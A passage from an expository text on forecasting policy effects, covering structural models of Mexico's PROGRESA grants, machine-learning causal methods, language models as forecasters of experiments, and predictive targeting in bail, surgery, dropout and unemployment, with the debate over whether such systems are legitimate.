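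Forecasting the grant's effect is a harder test than forecasting the attendance rate, because a model can get the rate right mainly from how many children attended without the grant. For girls aged 12 to 15, the model forecast an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and the trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the comparison used. For boys, it forecast an effect of similar size, but the trial's estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. That difference may be partly due to chance, since Todd and Wolpin restricted their sample to families without land, and in the full trial the effects for boys were about as large as those for girls.

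The model did worst for children who had fallen behind in school and had finished sixth grade. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the trial's own estimates for this group were imprecise. Attendance fell sharply after primary school, so a government would particularly want an accurate forecast for these children.

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare grants that Mexico had not tried. The trial could not compare them, because Mexican law did not allow different payments to different eligible families. In the simulations, the original grant added 0.54 years to the average girl's schooling at a cost of about 26,000 pesos per family. Halving the payments halved the gain. Nearly all younger children attended school anyway, so paying only from sixth grade and raising those payments by 43 percent increased the gain by about a quarter at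 the same cost. An unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year achieved a fifth of the original gain and cost roughly ten times as much.

Nobody has run trials of these alternatives in the same villages. A structural model by Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago offers some support. It made different assumptions, though it was also estimated on families receiving the grant, and it too predicted a large gain from moving money to the later grades.

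Other researchers have since tested structural models against trials, with mixed results. Todd and Wolpin (2023) review many of these tests in *The Best of Both Worlds*. A much simpler model, which leaves out planning ahead, produced reliable forecasts for PROGRESA and for a similar programme in Ecuador. A model of job search, fitted to the control group in a Canadian trial of wage subsidies, accurately forecast how quickly people in British Columbia would move from welfare to work, but it forecast more such moves in New Brunswick than occurred.

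Theory can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Households usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer, so a standard model of food demand predicted that PROGRESA's payments would lower that share, but it rose. The researchers suspected that this was because the programme paid women, which gave them more say over spending. In households headed by single women, the model's parameters did not change when the payments began, which supports this explanation.

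Most of these tests were retrospective. Todd and Wolpin kept the families with grants out of the estimation, but other researchers had already published results from the trial. A modeller who knows that a grant raised attendance is unlikely to settle on a model in which it did not. Publishing forecasts before the results are known, as the VIEWS entrants did, would rule out this influence.

### Flexible models in unfamiliar settings

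Structural models may succeed because of the theory in them, or a flexible model trained on the same data might have done as well. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of model on a problem with plenty of data. They used experiments in which people stated the certain sum they valued as much as a lottery ticket with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

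One economic model was expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities and value each extra dollar a little less than the one before. Another was cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters and in which people can also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The flexible models were a random forest and a kernel regression, which bases its forecast for a lottery mainly on similar lotteries in the data.

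When the researchers trained and tested the models on data from the same group, both flexible models had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but their lead was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the test group itself. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often predicted as well as prospect theory in a new group, but its worst errors were much larger.

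An example similar to one in the paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected utility model can fit this by setting the utility of *z* dollars to *z* to the power 0.58. For a new lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, the fitted model gives a value of about $10.90. A decision tree trained only on the first lottery forecasts $3, although the new lottery always pays at least $10.

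The evidence fits this explanation. In one of the 14 papers, participants in 30 countries judged almost exactly the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers used only these groups, the two kinds of model had nearly identical errors in new countries, even though people's answers differed. Three of the 44 groups judged lotteries with a single fixed pair of prizes. When the models trained on one of these three, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they trained on other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap.

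Flexible models therefore seem to transfer well to new people answering the same questions, but badly to new questions. A new policy usually changes the question. For example, a grant that nobody has received is outside the range of the data, like a lottery with larger prizes than any the model was fitted to.

The experiment is still only an analogy for policy. Andrews and colleagues assumed that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones, and they note that the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to meet this assumption. Michael Gechter and colleagues provide closer evidence in a 2019 study of school grants like PROGRESA. Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that they found structural models gave better recommendations for new places than flexible models did, but that more studies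 are needed to find out how widely this holds.

### Estimating effects with machine learning

Econometricians have also adapted machine learning to estimate the effects of policies. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed in the 2010s, uses flexible models only for the parts of the problem that are ordinary prediction. The labour ministry could apply it to its training centres, which it tends to open where work is scarce:

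1. It trains one model to predict next year's unemployment in a district from all the other features, and a second to predict the number of centres from the same features.
2. It subtracts each prediction from the actual figure. A district with five centres where the model predicted four has a residual of +1.
3. It regresses the unemployment residuals on the centre residuals. If districts with one unexpected centre tend to have unemployment 0.2 points below the prediction, the estimated effect of a centre is −0.2 points.

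The models make their predictions for each district after training on other districts, so that overfitting does not distort the residuals. In symbols, if *Y* is unemployment, *D* the number of centres, *X* the other features and hats mark predictions, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D(X_i))\,(Y_i - \hat Y(X_i))}{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D(X_i))^2}.$$

Subtracting the predictions removes the influence of every measured reason for opening a centre. The method works only if the remaining differences in the number of centres are as good as random. A lottery among districts would ensure this, and a funding rule with an arbitrary cut-off might come close. But if the ministry opened centres where it had heard privately that a factory would close, the estimate would wrongly include the lost jobs as an effect of the centres, however accurate the predictions were.

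Causal forests, developed by Susan Athey, Stefan Wager and others, estimate how an effect differs between people. The quantity of interest is

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,],$$

where *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with the policy and *Y*(0) the outcome without it. An ordinary forest looks for questions that separate high outcomes from low ones. A causal forest looks for questions that separate people for whom the policy works well from those for whom it works badly. It typically uses half of each tree's sample to choose the questions and the other half to measure the effects, so that chance differences do not pass for real ones. In a trial of a school grant, it might find that attendance rose by nine points among children who had finished primary school and by one point among younger children. A ministry could use that to decide whom to pay.

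Causal forests also need random or nearly random variation in who receives the policy. If a trial offers only one size of grant, neither method can estimate the effect of doubling it without further assumptions. Both work well for evaluating a policy that some people have already received, but Todd and Wolpin built their model to forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has received yet.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

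Large language models offer another way to forecast the effects of untried policies, because their training text describes how people behave in many situations. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this on 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others did not, and all then answered a question. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

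GPT-4's training data might have included some of these experiments, just as the pretrained inflation models' training data might have included the inflation rates they forecast. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that were unpublished when the training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, strong evidence that memorization does not explain the result.

A correlation ignores the scale of the forecasts, however. If the real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and the forecasts are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is 1, but a government relying on the forecasts would expect effects two and a half times as large as the real ones. GPT-4's forecasts tended to be too large. They were also less accurate for very large studies that compared many similar interventions, where the differences between interventions are small.

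In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies, so the answers could not have been in any training data. They gave language models detailed records of particular people and asked the models to answer as those people would. The correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2. Matching individuals' answers is harder than forecasting an average effect, so the two results are compatible. A ministry that wants to know a policy's average effect needs only the easier kind of forecast.

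These tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But most of the evidence concerns what people say in a survey minutes after reading something. Predicting those answers well is weak evidence that a model can predict whether a grant will lead parents to keep a child in school for years. A fair test would be to have a language model predict the results of large field trials before anyone knows them, and compare its errors with those of a structural model and of a forecast of no effect.

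### Agent-based policy simulations checked afterwards

Agent-based models are built to answer questions about new policies, but few modellers have published a forecast of a policy's effect and later compared it with the outcome. The April 2020 simulation of Austria's lockdown was close to actual GDP for that year, but its estimate of the lockdown's effect could not be checked because Austria's GDP without the lockdown could not be observed.

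In an older case, NASDAQ, the American stock exchange, commissioned an agent-based simulation before it reduced the smallest step by which share prices could change. Eric Bonabeau reported in 2002 that, surprisingly, smaller steps in the simulation could make it harder for the market to find the right price, and so widen the gap between buying and selling prices. NASDAQ switched to one-cent steps in 2001, and studies found that the gap then narrowed substantially. This does not refute the simulation, which showed a possible outcome under some mixes of traders, but a forecast that the gap would widen would have been wrong.

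A recent benchmark, *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025), does little to fill this gap. It gave AI agents 285 tasks in simulating policies, such as calibrating the behaviour of simulated people. On the 20 most complete tasks, the best agent scored 24.5 percent on a measure of how closely its text matched a reference answer written by experts. The score is out of date, because the agents used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. More importantly, matching an expert's text does not test whether a simulated policy would have the same effect as a real one.

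A trial like PROGRESA would test a simulation's forecast of a new grant. The modeller would calibrate the simulation to the control villages, add the grant, and publish the forecast effect before seeing data from the villages that received the grant. Comparing the forecast with those data would also test the effects a simulation is supposed to add, such as any rise in child wages when many children leave work at once.

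## School dropout and other decisions about individuals: when an accurate prediction helps

Todd and Wolpin had to forecast how a grant would change school attendance, so an accurate forecast of attendance without the grant would not have been enough. Other decisions are easier because the official already knows what the action does and needs only to forecast the circumstances. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that such decisions are common, that economists had neglected them, and that machine learning suits them.

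### Umbrellas and rain dances

They compare two people thinking about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella, so she needs to know the chance of rain. The other faces a drought and is considering a rain dance, so he needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If *Y* is the outcome (rain), *X*₀ the decision and π the payoff, the value of doing a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}.$$

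The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on *Y* and so requires a forecast. The second is the value of changing *Y* multiplied by the action's effect on *Y*, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no direct value. The model with the lowest holdout error is the right choice for an umbrella decision, as it is for the labour ministry's benefit budget.

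Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation improves life for years, but recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. About 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months later. They fitted a lasso to two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 features from earlier insurance claims, and used it to rank the rest by their risk of dying in that period.

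Among the 1 percent with the highest forecast risk, 43.5 percent died. (This figure is from the article's table. The text gives 56 percent, but the lower figure fits the statement that this group accounted for a tenth of all futile operations.) Giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to eligible patients of medium risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much pain the operation relieves in each group. The riskiest patients had no fewer doctor's visits or injections for joint pain than others, which suggests that they needed the operation about as much.

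### Bail and the outcomes nobody saw

Bail is a harder case. An American judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, based on what the person would probably do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained boosted trees on New York City cases to forecast this behavior. "Crime" in their main results means failing to appear in court, the risk that state law told judges to consider.

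The data contain outcomes only for the people whom judges released. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, and judges may have jailed people for reasons that the records omit, such as their behaviour at the hearing. The researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. With invented numbers, the comparison works as follows:

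1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80.
2. The algorithm ranks the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and "jails" the ten with the highest forecast risk. This leaves 80 people, the same number that the strict judges released.
3. The outcomes of all 80 are known, because a lenient judge did release them. If 8 of them missed court, against 11 of the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better at the same jailing rate.

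This test only covers making lenient judges stricter, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom every judge would jail. To simulate replacing all the judges' decisions, the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which understates the risk if judges had noticed something that the records omit. In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. The first test supports the claim that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do, but the estimated size of the gain depends on the simulation.

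A judge may also care about violence or racial equality, so an algorithm that forecasts only missed hearings could improve on the judge's decisions for that outcome and do worse on the others. In the simulation, crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and racial disparities also fell. Researchers are still improving the methods for handling missing outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods that Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tested on criminal justice data.

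Bail is close to an umbrella problem because jail certainly prevents a person from missing court, so the judge needs only a forecast of who would miss it if released. But people who are jailed can also lose their jobs or homes, and jail can affect their later behaviour. A forecast of missed hearings doesn't measure that harm.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Schools have no equally reliable way to prevent dropout. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's probability of finishing high school on time. Each year the state trained random forests and boosted trees on five earlier cohorts, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and school size. School staff could look up each pupil's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

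Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes. The area under the curve was 0.80, compared with 0.86 in an early evaluation of the system. The system ranked pupils well for a life outcome, given how poorly the Fragile Families teams predicted grades and evictions. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and just under 70 percent at high risk. Because most high-risk pupils still graduated on time, the label would usually be wrong if read as a forecast of dropout.

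The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.60. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at the same risk, although the state had introduced the system partly to narrow racial gaps.

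To test whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils received the high-risk label if they scored below about 0.755. Pupils at 0.754 and 0.756 are practically the same, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates should come from the label and whatever help it triggered. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, the estimated effect of the label was a 4.8 percentage point increase in on-time graduation. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped a great deal or not at all.

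An accurate score can raise graduation rates only if someone acts on it, and part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what help students got because of the label. About two thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on them and did not systematically record what schools did.

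Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about the school and district, such as school size, average test scores and local income. From about 40,000 holdout pupils, they took the 11 percent whom each model ranked as most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk. In the full model's group, 61 percent of pupils graduated, compared with 68 percent in the school and district model's group.

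They argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group of about 4,400 pupils produces 220 more graduates. The argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. If it instead prevents one dropout in ten, helping the group chosen by the full model's individual scores, which contains about 1,700 future non-graduates, would produce 170 more graduates. Helping the other group, which contains about 1,400, would produce 140. The discontinuity does not show which assumption is right, because it measures the effect only near the cut-off.

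Targeting by school also needs no individual records, and it suits remedies such as smaller classes, which help a whole school. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. But targeting by school can miss struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 percent of the holdout pupils were outside the group that the school and district model would target, although the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race, and the researchers warn against applying their result to places such as New York City.

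### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Early warning systems send help to the pupils most likely to drop out. That is the best use of the help only if those pupils also gain the most from it. Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and three groups of 100 pupils:

| Group | Dropouts without tutoring | Dropouts with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who have almost stopped attending | 60 | 58 | 2 |
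| Pupils who attend but are failing mathematics | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Pupils with good grades | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Allocating tutoring places with a perfect risk model would give them all to the first group and prevent two dropouts, while giving them to the second group would prevent twelve. Better forecasts of dropout risk (the first column) would not change this. Tutoring is meant to change the outcome, so the decision depends on how much it reduces dropout (the last column).

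The same thing happened in a field experiment with more than 53,000 American college students, which *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses. The college sent students reminders to renew their financial aid by an early deadline. In one year of the experiment, 37 percent filed early without a reminder, and reminders raised this by 6.4 percentage points on average. Reminding the students least likely to file worked less well than other ways of choosing, plausibly because a reminder does little for someone who has already decided to leave college. Choosing students with a middling likelihood of filing worked best. The researchers estimated that reminding half the students by their preferred rule would achieve about 75 percent of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 50 percent for a random half.

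Targeting by risk remains popular because risk is easier to estimate than how much each person would gain from help. A risk model can learn from everyone who went without help. Estimating who gains most, for example with a causal forest, requires random or nearly random variation in who was helped, and the differences in gain between people are often small and noisy. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that targeting by risk usually did better than choosing people at random. In its simulations of more accurate estimates of gain, targeting by gain consistently did better than targeting by risk, even when the estimates were somewhat biased, unless the policymaker had an extremely strong preference for helping those at highest risk. Some officials do have that preference, and for them a risk ranking may be right even when it prevents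 fewer bad outcomes.

### Better forecasts or more help

An agency with money to spend could improve its forecasts or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out how to compare the two. Their agency wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can screen a share α. If outcomes and forecasts both follow bell curves, the fraction of the worst-off that it finds is

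$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\,\rho\big)}{\beta}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{R^2}.$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs. Take 1,000 newly unemployed people, of whom 150 will stay unemployed for more than a year. The formula gives:

| Agency's choice | People screened | Holdout R-squared | Long-term unemployed found |
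|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at random | 150 | 0 | 23 |
| Use a typical model | 150 | 0.15 | 48 |
| Improve the model | 150 | 0.25 | 58 |
| Screen more people | 250 | 0.15 | 70 |

Screening another tenth of the population finds 22 more people, and raising R-squared by a tenth finds about 9 or 10 more. The ratio of the two gains, here about 2.3, is called the prediction-access ratio. The agency should screen more people unless that costs more than 2.3 times as much as the better model. A first model is also worth having, since the table shows that going from random choice to an R-squared of 0.15 more than doubles the number found. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in prediction matter most when forecasts explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

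They tested this on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained boosted trees on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and scored forecasts for 2015, so that every training outcome would have been known before the forecasts were made. The model's R-squared was 0.15. Screening the riskiest 10 percent found 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25 percent found 56 percent, somewhat more than the bell-curve formula gives. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40 percent of all jobseekers. Expanding screening again helped more than an equal improvement in R-squared, except when the employment office already screened a large share of people.

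A decision tree with only four levels of questions lost 1 to 8 percent of the boosted trees' value. It fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker can read it and explain it to a jobseeker. An office could make up the loss by screening a few more people.

These results assume that finding a person counts as a success whether or not the office can help her, and that a false alarm does no harm beyond its cost. The conclusion might differ for a programme with a strong but expensive treatment. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) calculated the gains directly from a programme's own records instead of assuming bell curves. Besides the German records, they used household surveys from Ethiopia, where a planner can choose how much data to collect, how many households to pay and how much to pay each. They found no general rule for which investment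 is best. Under the best plan for a given budget, an extra euro brings the same gain in each use, so a planner who finds that one use brings more should move money there.

Whether to target people or places also depends on the setting. Using a simple model, Ali Shirali and colleagues showed in 2024 that targeting individuals beats targeting units, such as schools or districts, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If most people in need live in a few places, a small budget can go there with little waste. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends their model to cases where privacy rules limit the data. Wisconsin fits the pattern, but a 2025 study of eviction prevention found that outreach to individually chosen tenants did substantially better than outreach by neighbourhood.

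### Are such systems legitimate?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) object to using machine-learning forecasts about individuals to make decisions about them. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other documents, they concluded that this practice tends to "fail on its own terms", because the same flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They argue that any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

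Their first objection is that a good forecast need not lead to a good decision, as in the tutoring example. A forecast can even be accurate because it does harm, like the forecast of low vaccination that brought about low vaccination. If doctors stop treating patients who are predicted to do badly, the patients' decline will seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out the conditions under which this happens and recommends judging models by how they change treatment and patients' health. Conversely, a dropout system that works can look less accurate, because help keeps some of the pupils labelled high risk in school.

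A second objection is that the outcome in the data may not be the one that matters. Police records contain arrests, but courts want to know about crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, people there are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, so adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its forecasts of arrests but can worsen its forecasts of crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* therefore disputes the common advice to give a risk model every available feature. Holdout error is also measured against arrests, so it cannot reveal this problem.

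Wang and colleagues also argue that life outcomes are hard to predict, that the people a system judges often differ from those in its training data, and that accuracy varies between groups. They add that people cannot effectively contest their scores and may change their behaviour to improve them. These objections are stronger in some cases than in others. Wisconsin's scores had unequal errors between groups and no established remedy, so requiring the state to justify them would have exposed real faults. The bail study is less open to their first objection, because a judge must decide on every defendant and jail does prevent missed hearings.

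Defenders reply that algorithms should be compared with the decisions people make now, whose errors usually go unmeasured. A biased or inaccurate algorithm may still be less biased and more accurate than a judge. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, compared the benefits of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education with their net cost to the government. In all four areas, the algorithms more than paid for themselves. They conclude that developing and testing more algorithms deserves much more money, but not that governments should necessarily expand these systems. The returns also depend on officials using the forecasts, and a judge who disagrees with an algorithm's priorities may ignore it.

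Algorithms do not always predict much better than people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 online participants to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with nearly identical results, but found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was largest when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely receive such immediate feedback, so the original experiment, which provided it, probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement.

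A second reply is that a forecasting system need not be complex or secret. *Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a method its developers applied to missed court hearings. A procedure selects a handful of features, a regression estimates their weights, and the analyst rounds the weights to small whole numbers. The rule for court hearings needed only the defendant's age and number of earlier missed hearings, and it forecast about as well as machine-learning models with dozens of features. COMPAS, by contrast, draws on more than 130 variables, and its formula is a trade secret. With the simple rule, a judge can add up the points in court, and a defendant whose record wrongly lists a missed hearing can see how many points the mistake added to his score.
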